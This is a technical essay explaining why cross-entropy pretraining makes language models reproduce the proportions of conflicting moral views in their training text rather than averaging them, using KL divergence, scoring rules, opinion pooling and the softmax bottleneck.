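# Why cross-entropy training preserves conflicting moral views instead of averaging them

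## What a language model learns to predict, and three meanings of averaging

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train the models on enormous collections of books, news articles, forum threads and code, whose authors disagree about right and wrong. The same collection will contain essays against eating meat, recipes for pork belly, and writing by many people who think the question of whether eating meat is wrong is harder than either side admits.

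What happens to that disagreement depends on cross-entropy, the quantity that training minimizes. Whether a model fitted to everybody ends up with the average of everybody's moral views depends on what "average" means. The word has at least three possible meanings here, and cross-entropy training matches only one of them.

### Tokens and the next-token distribution

The pieces of text are called *tokens*, and each is a word or part of a word. Developers fix the list of tokens before training starts. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, says the list usually has between ten thousand and a hundred thousand entries.

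The model's network takes the text so far (the *context*) and computes one score for each token on the list. A fixed formula, the softmax, then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which form the *next-token distribution*. Nearly all of the probability is on one token after "The capital of France is", but it is spread over many tokens after "The story begins with". To write a longer text, the program picks a token, appends it to the context, and computes a new distribution for the next position.

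### Pretraining and post-training

A model gets its probabilities in stages. In *pretraining*, an optimisation procedure runs through the collected text and repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, to raise the probability of the token that came next. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. This stage produces a *pretrained model*, or base model, which only continues text.

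*Post-training* turns the pretrained model into an assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers take dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the parameters to make helpful and accurate replies more probable and harmful ones less so. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that the field has lately added the term "mid-training" for some of this later work. The distinction that matters here is between fitting a model to text as people wrote it and changing the model afterwards to suit a purpose.

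Marks and his co-authors at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, propose that pretraining teaches a model to write as a great many characters, since continuing a forum argument well requires capturing how each participant argues, what they want and how they write. Their hypothesis, *the persona selection model*, is that pretraining produces a distribution over these characters and post-training shifts the weight among them. The result is still a distribution, so chance and context continue to affect which character appears in a given reply. The researchers say they are unsure how complete the hypothesis is, but it fits the subject well because a model that can write as both a vegan activist and a cattle farmer has not averaged their views on beef into one moderate position.

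### The loss

*Cross-entropy* is the training loss, the number that pretraining tries to make small. In the notation of *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026), slightly simplified, it is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(c,\,x)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[-\log p_\theta(x \mid c)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training text, $c$ is a context from it, $x$ is the token that followed $c$, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $p_\theta(x \mid c)$ is the probability that the model gave to $x$ after $c$. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all positions in the training text.

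With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the *nat*. The loss is zero for a token that had probability 1, about 0.51 nats at probability 0.6, 1.20 at 0.3, 2.30 at 0.1, and 6.91 at 0.001. It grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a model incurs a large loss when it gives almost no probability to something people do write.

Training text isn't labelled with the proportions in which people give different answers. *Learning to vary* (2025), a paper on how well language models reproduce the variety of words that people choose, explains that the target at each position puts all of the probability on the word the author wrote and none on the alternatives. The targets can show a spread of answers only when a context recurs and a different author continues it differently. *Tracing LLM Behavior* calls the result the *empirical next-token distribution*, which is how often each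 token follows a given string in the training data.

Contexts longer than a few words rarely repeat exactly, but learning doesn't strictly require them to. Aboulalaâ points out that the network represents contexts with similar continuations by similar internal vectors, so what it learns in one context carries over to others that never occurred in the data. Someone who writes "I see nothing wrong with a steak" can therefore raise the probability of "fine" after a sentence about meat that they never wrote.

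### An example: 60, 30 and 10

Suppose many authors in the training text write "Eating meat is morally", and 60% of them continue with "fine", 30% with "wrong" and 10% with "complicated". If each of these words is a single token, the empirical next-token distribution after that phrase gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

The figures are invented, but real people divide in roughly this way. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, PhilPeople's *Survey Results* show 48.02% accepting or leaning towards the view that eating animals and animal products is permissible, and 26.47% towards the view that animal products are permissible but eating animals is not. The figure for the view that neither is permissible is 18.37%, according to the result of a forecasting question that Pablo (2019) posted on Metaculus in *PhilPapers survey mini-series*. Philosophers are an unusual sample, so there is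 no reason to expect the same shares in text from the web.

### Three things that "averaging" can mean

The crudest kind of averaging produces *one middle position*. If the stances are placed on a line, with "fine" at 0, "complicated" at 0.5 and "wrong" at 1, their mean is 0.35, the view that eating meat is about one third wrong, which no author in the example holds. Some statistical models do average this way. If a model must output a single number, and its loss is the squared distance from the right answer, the mean is its best output, which is sensible for house prices. A language model's tokens aren't arranged on a line, so no token lies 35% of the way from "fine" to "wrong". The loss treats "complicated" as one more token, not as a midpoint, and it gets 10% because 10% of the authors wrote it.

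A second kind averages the *probabilities* and leaves the positions alone. Give each author $i$ a distribution $p_i$ over next tokens and a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to one, and take the weighted arithmetic mean:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(x)$$

This is the *mixture*, which the literature on combining opinions calls the linear pool. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) describes sampling from it by choosing one author at random according to the weights, then drawing from that author's distribution alone. The paper compares this to a random dictatorship. The chosen author alone determines what is written, and no other author can veto it. In the example, the mixture is 60/30/10.

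Finally there is the weighted *geometric* mean, rescaled so that the probabilities again add up to one:

$$p_{\log}(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i p_i(x)^{w_i}$$

$Z$ is the rescaling constant. This formula is usually called the *logarithmic pool*, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that it is equivalent to taking the arithmetic mean of the experts' log-odds. Because the formula multiplies probabilities, very small ones strongly affect the result. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one expert gives an outcome a probability of 0.001, another gives it 0.5, and the logarithmic pool with equal weights gives it about 0.03. The arithmetic mean would be about 0.25. Lee and colleagues note that if even one participant gives an outcome zero probability, its pooled probability is also zero.

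The meat example shows the difference more clearly if each writer has a probability distribution over answers. Suppose two thirds of the writers belong to a camp that usually writes "fine" and one third to a camp that usually writes "wrong". Members of both camps write "complicated" one time in ten and the other camp's word one time in a thousand.

| Next token | First camp (weight 2/3) | Second camp (weight 1/3) | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean, rescaled |
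|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fine" | 89.9% | 0.1% | 60% | 46% |
| "wrong" | 0.1% | 89.9% | 30% | 5% |
| "complicated" | 10% | 10% | 10% | 49% |

The arithmetic mean reproduces the 60/30/10 split. The geometric mean makes "complicated" the most probable answer, although it is nobody's first choice, because it is the only word to which both camps give more than a tiny probability. If each camp never wrote the other's word, "complicated" would get 100%. If training took the geometric mean, people would be right to worry that training on everyone must produce a model that refuses to take sides.

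### The thesis

For a given context, cross-entropy is lowest when the model's next-token distribution equals the mixture of the authors' distributions, with each author weighted by their share of the training text in that context. After "Eating meat is morally", this gives next-token probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A single middle position or the geometric mean of the authors' distributions gives a higher loss unless it coincides with the mixture, as it does when every author writes the same thing.

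Cross-entropy training does average moral views in one sense: it averages their probabilities, which is why the views themselves survive. The weights in this average depend on the amount of text, not the number of people, so a blogger with a thousand posts about veganism counts a thousand times as much as a reader who commented once.

Research on opinion pooling concerns what a group ought to believe, so its doubts about linear pooling are not an objection to the claim that a language model learns a mixture. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, introduce the subject as the problem of resolving a disagreement into a single set of opinions. For that purpose, Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, hold that linear pooling may be justifiable as a fair procedure but not on epistemic grounds (as a route to accurate beliefs), whereas geometric pooling may be. Pretraining,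 by contrast, teaches a model to predict the next token. If 30% of writers write "wrong", then 0.3 is the correct probability for that token, whatever the moral truth about eating meat. Giving it that probability does not make the model 30% confident that eating meat is wrong. Aboulalaâ makes the same distinction when he calls a token probability an estimated frequency and not a degree of belief.

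Lee and colleagues build their theory of a network's internal parts on the logarithmic pool. One reason is that when several parts of a network add their scores before the softmax, the corresponding probabilities multiply, which is geometric pooling. This describes how a network can arrive at its output but does not determine which output has the lowest loss, so a network that multiplies probabilities internally can still output 60/30/10.

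### What the distribution contains and what one answer says

Aboulalaâ advises against the phrase "predict the next best word" because the model outputs the entire distribution, "a measure, not a point". A separate rule, called *decoding*, chooses one word from that distribution. Decoding therefore determines which stance gets printed, given the probability that training assigned to each stance.

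A model's answers can give a misleading picture of the distribution it has learned. Take a pretrained model that has matched the example perfectly. If the program draws tokens according to their probabilities, about three answers in ten will be "wrong". If it always takes the most probable token, the same model will answer "fine" every time. A thousand identical answers are therefore poor evidence that the minority view has gone. A reply of "complicated" doesn't show that the model has blended the two camps either, since one author in ten wrote that, and post-training might have raised the figure. To find out what the distribution contains, a researcher has to read the probabilities directly or draw many samples from the unaltered probabilities.

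### What kinds of evidence can settle

The part of the thesis about where the loss has its minimum can be proved with algebra, and no experiment could overturn it. But the proof doesn't show that a real network gets anywhere near that minimum after a finite number of training steps on a finite amount of text.

Testing whether a model has learned the proportions of views in its training data requires experiments. The clearest are those in which the researchers know who wrote what, because they can work out the correct proportions and compare the model's probabilities with them. However, the text in these experiments is usually somewhat artificial. Opinion surveys capture real moral disagreement, but the comparison is harder to interpret because the people who answer surveys are not the people who wrote the training data. A mismatch could mean that the model failed to match its data or that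 the data never resembled the public.

Assistants raise a further problem because they have been post-trained, and most users only read output from post-trained models. Comparing a model before and after this stage shows how post-training changed the spread of views. Researchers can also ask a model the same moral question many times at different settings of *temperature*, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before sampling. Such tests come closest to what users see. But if the model is an assistant, a narrow range of answers could come from pretraining, post-training or decoding.

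## Theory: why matching the spread of views gives the lowest loss

A few lines of algebra prove that copying the authors' proportions gives the lowest cross-entropy. The proof works for any number of words and any proportions, and it doesn't depend on whether the text is about morality.

### Splitting the loss in two

Fix one context. Write $p(x)$ for the share of authors who continue with token $x$, and $q(x)$ for the model's probability of $x$. The average loss in that context is

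$$H(p,q) = -\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)$$

Adding and subtracting $\log p(x)$ inside the sum changes nothing, but it separates the loss into two parts:

$$H(p,q) = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}_{\text{entropy of the data}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The entropy depends only on how divided the authors are. It doesn't contain $q$, so training can lower the loss only by reducing the other part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the data, KL(data || model), also called *forward KL*.

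Forward KL can't fall below zero. For any positive number $u$, $\ln u \le u - 1$, and the two sides are equal only at $u = 1$. Putting $q(x)/p(x)$ in place of $u$, and summing over the tokens that at least one author wrote, gives

$$-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \;\le\; \sum_x p(x)\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} - 1\right) = \sum_x q(x) - \sum_x p(x) \;\le\; 0$$

The last step holds because the authors' shares sum to one and the model's probabilities for the same tokens sum to at most one. Equality requires $q(x) = p(x)$ for every token. So the loss has a unique minimum at the data distribution, where it equals the entropy of that distribution. This is Gibbs' inequality, and *TokenPB* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, uses it to prove the same result for cross-entropy training in general.

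A language model has to do this for a huge number of contexts at once. *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (2026) gives the expected loss across contexts as the average entropy plus the average forward KL. This loss is lowest when the model matches the true distribution in each context, provided it can represent that distribution. Aboulalaâ adds that the forward KL between whole texts equals the sum of the forward KLs at each position, with each context weighted by how often it occurs. Fitting whole essays is therefore the same task as fitting one token at a time, and a wrong proportion after a common phrase adds more to the total loss than the same error after a rare one.

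### The cost of compromise and of majority rule

In the 60/30/10 example, the losses of some possible models are as follows.

| Model | "fine" | "wrong" | "complicated" | Cross-entropy (nats) | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the authors | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.898 | 0 |
| Equal thirds | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.099 | 0.201 |
| Winner-takes-all | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.854 | 0.956 |
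| Compromise | 5% | 5% | 90% | 2.707 | 1.809 |
| Always "fine" | 100% | 0% | 0% | infinite | infinite |

For the matching model, the sum is 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303, which is 0.898 nats. This is the entropy of the authors' answers, and no model can get a lower average loss on them without further context.

The compromise model does much worse. Nine authors in ten write a word to which it gave a probability of only 5%, for a loss of 3.00 nats each. The high probability it gave "complicated" reduces the loss on the tenth author, but not nearly enough to compensate. Cross-entropy gives no partial credit for closeness, so the middle answer isn't the safe bet it would be when guessing someone's age.

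The winner-takes-all model has a loss of only 0.02 nats for each author in the majority, but 4.61 nats for every other author. A model that gives each word a probability of one third, regardless of the actual proportions, has a lower loss than either of these two. The geometric mean of the two camps in the previous section's example, at about 46/5/49, has a loss of roughly 1.45 nats, which is better than the blunter compromise but still far above 0.898.

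### Why an honest forecast is the best forecast

A *proper scoring rule* is a formula for grading probability forecasts that gives the best expected score to the forecaster's honest probability. For example, a weather forecaster who thinks rain has a 70% chance can't expect a better score by announcing 100% or 50%. The rule is *strictly* proper if the honest forecast is the only one that gets the best expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Brier's search in 1950 for a score that forecasters couldn't improve by being dishonest.

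The cross-entropy loss on one token is strictly proper, and *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) describes next-token training in these terms. The model is like a forecaster predicting which word the next author will write. It gets the best expected score by giving each word a probability equal to the share of authors who would write it.

This result depends on the logarithm. Suppose developers trained a model to maximise the average *probability* of the next word instead of its average log-probability. The matching model would score 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46, while a model that always answered "fine" would score 0.60. That rule isn't proper, because the best possible model under it always gives the most common answer and drops every minority view.

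All other strictly proper rules also have their optimum at 60/30/10, but the rules differ in how they score models that miss it. The version of Brier's score for several possible answers adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened (1 for the word that occurred, 0 for the rest). Under this score, the model that always says "fine" is 0.26 above the minimum and the compromise model is about 1.0 above it. Cross-entropy ranks these two the other way round, because always saying "fine" has an infinite loss. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data.

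Real models are always imperfect, so it matters that developers chose the logarithm, which gives an unusually large penalty for leaving a view out completely. They chose it for more mundane reasons. As Aboulalaâ explains, it is the only strictly proper rule, apart from rescaled versions of itself, that depends solely on the probability of the token that occurred. The logarithm also makes the loss of a long text the sum of the losses of its tokens.

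### The push on the scores

The proof locates the minimum without describing how training moves towards it. For that one has to look at the scores that enter the softmax. If $z_k$ is the score of token $k$, the loss on a single occurrence of token $x$ is

$$-\log q(x) = -z_x + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The slope of this loss with respect to $z_k$ is $q(k) - 1$ if $k$ is the token that occurred, and $q(k)$ if it isn't. Averaging over all the authors in the context gives

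$$\frac{\partial H(p,q)}{\partial z_k} = q(k) - p(k)$$

This slope is the model's probability minus the frequency in the data. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) gives the same slope for forward KL, as expected, since forward KL and cross-entropy differ by a constant. Training moves each score against its slope, so a word's score rises while the model underestimates the word's frequency and falls while the model overestimates it.

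For the compromise model, the slopes are −0.55 for "fine", −0.25 for "wrong" and +0.80 for "complicated", so the next update moves probability from "complicated" to the other two answers. For the winner-takes-all model, the slopes are +0.38, −0.29 and −0.09, in the same order. The update lowers the probability of "fine", even though it is the majority view, because the model's probability for it is higher than the share of authors who hold it.

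At 60/30/10 the average slope is zero, but individual texts still push the scores up or down. A text that uses "fine" pushes the score of "fine" up by 0.4, because the model had given that word a probability of only 0.6. A text that uses another word pushes the score of "fine" down by 0.6. Out of ten texts, six push it up by 0.4 each and four push it down by 0.6 each, so the total is 2.4 in each direction and the pushes cancel. They cancel because the texts disagree, and each text raises only the score of the word its author wrote.

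Training adjusts a network's parameters, not its scores directly, so an update in one context also shifts the scores in others. Rounding can also cause small errors. Amos shows that when the model and the target are nearly equal, it can erase the difference $q - p$ or replace it with a false one, and that lower-precision number formats can make this worse. His examples isolate the arithmetic and don't measure the effect on large training runs, but it is unlikely to matter much for a view held by 30% of authors.

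### What squared error does instead

Suppose that an engineer codes "fine" as +1, "wrong" as −1 and "complicated" as 0, and trains a network to output a single number $f$ with the smallest squared error. If $t$ is the code of a randomly chosen author's answer and $\bar t$ is the mean of these codes, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f-t)^2\right] = (f-\bar t)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(t)$$

Like the entropy, the variance doesn't depend on the network. The best output is again the mean, which on this scale is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, a position nobody holds. Its error is 0.81, compared with 0.90 for an output of 0, the code for "complicated", and 1.30 for an output of +1, the majority's view. So under squared error, the compromise has a lower error than the majority view.

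Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, derived this decomposition for neural networks and warned that "the average of several correct target values is not necessarily itself a correct value". One of his test cases was a robot arm with two joints, which can often reach the same point with its elbow bent either way. A network trained on both solutions by least squares may output joint angles in between, which put the end of the arm in the wrong place. Bishop instead had the network output the parameters of a probability distribution made up of several bell curves, each with its own centre and weight, so that the output could represent both solutions.

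Bishop shows that squared error and cross-entropy both lead the network to output the average of its targets. Whether that average keeps the views separate depends on how the targets represent the answers. In next-token prediction, each word has its own position in the target vector, so "fine" is (1, 0, 0), "wrong" is (0, 1, 0) and "complicated" is (0, 0, 1). The average of these vectors over the authors is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which is the distribution of their answers. Squared error on the same vectors is Brier's score, and the same distribution minimizes it.

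Cross-entropy can still produce an average. If someone codes moral judgements as numbers between 0 and 1 and trains a single output with binary cross-entropy, the best output is the mean judgement. A classifier that rates how wrong an act is may therefore average people's views, as critics fear. A language model trained on the words those people wrote keeps their answers distinct because it combines a strictly proper loss with a separate probability for each possible answer.

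### Two ways to combine many authors

So far $p$ has stood for the pooled answers of everyone. The same reasoning works when each author, or each camp, has a distribution $p_i$ of its own and a weight $w_i$ equal to its share of the text. The average loss over the whole collection is then

$$\sum_i w_i\,H(p_i,q) = \sum_i w_i\,H(p_i) + \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,q)$$

Only the last sum depends on the model. Cross-entropy training is therefore a search for the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of KL(author || model), and that distribution is the mixture. To see why, insert the mixture $p_{\text{mix}} = \sum_i w_i p_i$ into the logarithm, which splits the sum again:

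$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,q) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,p_{\text{mix}}) + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{mix}}\,\|\,q)$$

The first term on the right measures how far the authors are from their own average and does not depend on the model. The other term is zero when $q = p_{\text{mix}}$ and positive otherwise.

Reversing the arguments gives a different winner. By the definition of the logarithmic pool, $\sum_i w_i \log p_i(x)$ equals $\log p_{\log}(x) + \log Z$. Substituting this into the weighted sum of KL(model || author) gives

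$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_i) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\log}) - \log Z$$

The minimum is now at the logarithmic pool. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) credits both results to a 2007 paper by Amari. *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging* (Abdelnaby, Honor and Leahy, 2026) proves them differently, using Lagrange multipliers. It applies them to teams of robots that search for a target and must merge their maps when they regain contact.

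The difference can be large. Suppose two camps have equal weight. One gives "fine", "wrong" and "complicated" probabilities of 90%, 0.1% and 9.9%, and the other gives them 0.1%, 90% and 9.9%. For each answer, the logarithmic pool takes the square root of the product of the two camps' probabilities, which gives 0.030, 0.030 and 0.099. Dividing by their sum, 0.159, gives "complicated" a probability of 62%, compared with 9.9% in each camp.

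| Combined distribution | "fine" | "wrong" | "complicated" | Average KL(camp \|\| model) | Average KL(model \|\| camp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 45% | 45% | 9.9% | 0.617 | 2.441 |
| Logarithmic pool | 19% | 19% | 62% | 1.219 | 1.839 |

Each distribution scores better than the other on one of the two measures. Cross-entropy training uses the measure on which the mixture scores better, so the compromise answer stays at 9.9%, which is how often people in both camps write it.

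Razafindralambo and colleagues compare the mixture to a logical OR and the logarithmic pool to a logical AND. An answer is probable under the mixture if at least one sizeable camp finds it probable, but under the logarithmic pool only if all of them find it at least somewhat probable. They also prove that the logarithmic pool does at least as well, in log-probability, as its members do on average. In the two-camp example, its loss on the combined text is 1.55 nats, compared with 3.39 for a model that copies either camp alone and 0.95 for the mixture. Someone who can't represent a divided public may do well to choose a compromise over one faction's view, but a language model can represent the division.

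A mixture that keeps every view also keeps mistaken ones, because it doesn't distinguish a mistaken minority from a well-informed one. Abdelnaby and colleagues point out that if one robot's faulty sensor reports a target that isn't there, the arithmetic mean carries the false sighting into the shared map. This is a defect when the robots are looking for a single target, so the researchers trust each robot more in the places it has visited. The same behavior suits a model that has to predict what people will write, since mistaken people write too.

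The people who wrote the training text would not choose the mixture either. Lee and colleagues measure each participant's welfare by how probable that participant would find the combined model's text. They prove that the mixture can never make some participants better off than under their own distributions without making others worse off. A logarithmic pool can sometimes benefit everyone when there are three or more possible answers. In the two-camp example, neither rule benefits everyone, but both camps do better under the logarithmic pool (an average log-probability of −2.76) than under the mixture (−3.39), because they would rather read "complicated" than the other side's word. The compromise model would be a good choice if training aimed to produce text that everybody could accept. But cross-entropy averages over the text people wrote, not the text the model writes, so their reaction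 to the model's output does not affect the loss.

### Mode-covering and mode-seeking

The two directions of KL differ in the distribution that supplies the weights:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,\text{model}) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{data}) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

On the left, the weights are the data frequencies, so a word that 30% of authors write keeps its weight of 0.3 even as the model's probability for it approaches zero. The model can therefore avoid a very large loss only by keeping some probability on every answer in the data. Researchers call this behaviour *mode-covering*, where a mode is a peak of the distribution, such as the answer of one camp. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), which studies how a small model can learn from a larger one, equates minimising this direction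 with ordinary supervised training.

In *reverse KL*, on the right, the weights are the model's own probabilities, so a word to which the model gives zero probability contributes zero, however many people write it. The divergence is large when the model often produces something that the data rarely contain. When the model can't match the data exactly, it usually concentrates on one peak and drops the others, which is called *mode-seeking*.

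*CoDMD* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on video generators, calculates the reverse KL for a model that can copy only one group from a mixture of groups that never overlap. The result is minus the log of that group's weight. In the meat example, reverse KL is 0.511 nats for always answering "fine", 1.204 for always answering "wrong", and 2.303 for always answering "complicated". Copying the largest group gives the lowest value, and there is no separate penalty for the views that the model drops. Forward KL is infinite for all three. Minimizing reverse KL can therefore make a limited model give only the most common view, which matters later because the reinforcement learning used in post-training often includes a reverse-KL term.

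Forward and reverse KL also differ in their slopes, which set how hard training pushes each word's score. The winner-takes-all model gives "wrong" a probability of 1%, while the authors' share is 30%. The push to raise the score of "wrong" is 0.29 under forward KL but only 0.038 under reverse KL, because Amos's formula for reverse KL multiplies each push by the model's current probability for that word. If the model's probabilities for "wrong" and "complicated" both fall to one in ten thousand, the forward push on "wrong" is still 0.30, while the reverse push is below 0.001. A view that the model has almost lost is therefore much harder to recover with reverse KL than with forward KL.

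These labels describe tendencies, because forward and reverse KL both reach their minimum at 60/30/10 if the model can match the data perfectly. Amos therefore ties the contrast to models that aren't expressive enough to do so. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports another exception in theory: as the target distribution gets flatter, reverse KL becomes equivalent to forward KL and stops narrowing the model's output. The paper's experiments with large language models didn't show reverse KL widening the output on average, so the exception may matter little in practice.

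Mode-covering also doesn't stop a model from adding answers. Aboulalaâ notes that forward KL has no term for tokens that never occur in the data, and he thinks this leaves room for a model to write new sentences. Adding them still raises the loss, because probabilities must sum to one and any probability given to new text is taken from text in the data. A model that puts 10% of its probability on words nobody wrote, and divides the rest in the right proportions, has an excess loss of 0.105 nats. This is small compared with the loss from dropping a camp, so a model that can't match the data exactly will tend to include too much.

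A low loss limits how far the model's shares can be from the true ones. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on image generators, bounds the error using Pinsker's inequality, which guarantees that if forward KL is below $\delta$, every share is within $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ of its true value. With an excess loss of 0.02 nats, therefore, no answer is off by more than 10 percentage points. This is fairly reassuring for a view held by 60% of authors but weak for one held by 10%. *TMPO* counts the guarantee as an advantage over methods that use reverse KL, though Pinsker's inequality holds for reverse KL as well. The advantage of forward KL is that it penalizes shares near zero more heavily. Deleting a 10% view altogether makes forward KL infinite but raises reverse KL by 0.105 nats.

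Names and symbols for the two directions of KL divergence differ between papers, so it helps to check the formulas. Amos writes $p$ for the target and $q$ for the model, so that $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is the reverse direction, whereas *TMPO* swaps the letters and calls $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ forward. Waghmare and Ziegel put the model first when they write the divergence of a scoring rule, although for the logarithmic score it is the same KL(data || model) as above. *Learning the Universe* (2026), a cosmology paper, defines forward KL in the usual way but then describes it as the direction that tends to collapse onto peaks, with reverse KL giving full coverage. This is the opposite of what the formulas suggest, though it may be a fair account of how training went on a very high-dimensional problem. The safest check is to see which distribution supplies the weights in the sum. If it is the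 data, leaving out a common view increases the divergence most.

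## Theory: when the argument fails or promises less than it seems

The proof that 60/30/10 gives the lowest loss assumes that the model can output 60/30/10. If it can't, cross-entropy can itself produce a compromise that nobody holds. This happens because of mode-covering, which protected minority views in the last section.

### One bell curve for two camps

Put moral positions on a line again. Half of the authors stand near −1 and half near +1, and each camp forms a narrow bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, so there is almost nobody around 0. Now suppose that the model can output only a single bell curve, with a centre $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ that training is free to choose. Its average loss is

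$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln q(x)\right] = \ln s + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi + \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(x-\mu)^2\right]}{2s^2}$$

The centre appears only in the squared distance, so the best centre is the mean of the authors' positions, which is 0. The best $s$ is then about 1.02. The fitted curve peaks at 0, where there are almost no authors, and 38% of its probability lies between −0.5 and +0.5, compared with 0.6% of the authors.

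| Model | Cross-entropy (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Two peaks, matching the authors | 0.50 | 0 |
| One wide curve centred on 0 | 1.44 | 3.7 |
| One narrow curve copying the camp at +1 | 24.8 | 0.69 |

Copying one camp leads to a very large loss on the other, so the wide curve has by far the lowest cross-entropy of any single curve. Under reverse KL, copying one camp gives a lower loss than the wide curve does.

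If $s$ is fixed, the model is a bell curve of fixed width, and the cross-entropy loss above is squared error, rescaled and shifted by a constant. Cross-entropy therefore can't preserve disagreement unless the model can represent it.

The same difficulty comes up in distillation, where developers train a small "student" model to match a large "teacher". Kim and Baek (2026), in *Explain in Your Own Words*, warn that a student of limited capacity can be overwhelmed if it has to match the teacher's whole distribution at every token. They restrict most of the matching to selected tokens.

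### Many peaks, but one context vector

Unlike a bell curve, a softmax over tokens can have two peaks, because each token has its own score and "complicated" does not sit on a line between "fine" and "wrong". For example, if authors are split evenly between "fine" and "wrong", a model can nearly match them with a score of 5 for each of those words and 0 for "complicated", which gives probabilities of 49.8%, 49.8% and 0.3%.

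This reply is mostly right, but it wrongly assumes that the network can set each score separately. The network first reduces the whole context to a list of $d$ numbers, the context vector $h_c$. Each token $x$ also has a list of $d$ numbers, $w_x$, which training adjusts but which is the same in every context. The token's score is the inner product of the two lists, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products.

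$$z_x = h_c \cdot w_x$$

A model may have a vocabulary of a hundred thousand tokens but only a few thousand entries in each vector, so it cannot produce most combinations of token scores.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, worked out when this prevents a perfect fit. Imagine a huge table $A$ with a row for every context and a column for every token, and the logarithm of the true probability in each cell. The *rank* of such a table is the smallest number of rows from which one can build all the others by scaling and adding. A model's table of scores can have a rank of at most $d$. Adding a constant to every score in a row leaves the probabilities unchanged, which gives the model a little slack. Even with a network that can compute any context vector, a perfect match in every context is possible only if $d$ is at least the lowest rank that such shifts of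 $A$ can reach. In particular, if

$$d < \mathrm{rank}(A) - 1$$

then the model gets at least one context wrong, whatever its parameters.

One wrong context wouldn't matter much, but Yang and his co-authors conjectured that natural language has a very high rank, perhaps close to the number of tokens, because small changes in context change what comes next in so many ways. They thought this was hard or impossible to prove. Their remedy was a *mixture of softmaxes*, in which the network computes several context vectors, turns each into a distribution, and averages the distributions. On a standard test corpus, this lowered perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy) from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters.

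They also tried averaging the context vectors first and applying a single softmax, which leaves the rank limit in place. Averaging after the softmax gives the arithmetic mean of the distributions, while averaging before it multiplies their probabilities and gives the logarithmic pool. So if one context vector reproduces the answers of the camp that writes "fine" and another reproduces those of the camp that writes "wrong", the vector halfway between them gives "complicated" too much probability, as the geometric mean did. Training may arrive at a different vector, but a single vector still has to give the right shares, and such a vector may not exist.

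### The king, the queen and the word "complicated"

Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, found a case where there isn't. A jester debates whether to bow first to the woman or to the king, and decides on the… The next word should be "woman" or "king". However, word vectors tend to form a parallelogram in which the step from "king" to "queen" equals the step from "man" to "woman". If the parallelogram is exact, the vectors of "king" and "woman" add up to the same thing as those of "queen" and "man", and so do their scores. Taking exponentials,

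$$q(\text{king})\,q(\text{woman}) = q(\text{queen})\,q(\text{man})$$

If "king" and "woman" are equally probable, neither can have a probability above 25%, because the combined probability of "queen" and "man" must be at least as high as that of "king" and "woman". Making the vectors longer doesn't raise this limit as long as they still form a parallelogram. Chang and McCallum prove a more general version for any set of words whose vectors are linearly dependent, under a mild condition on where those vectors lie.

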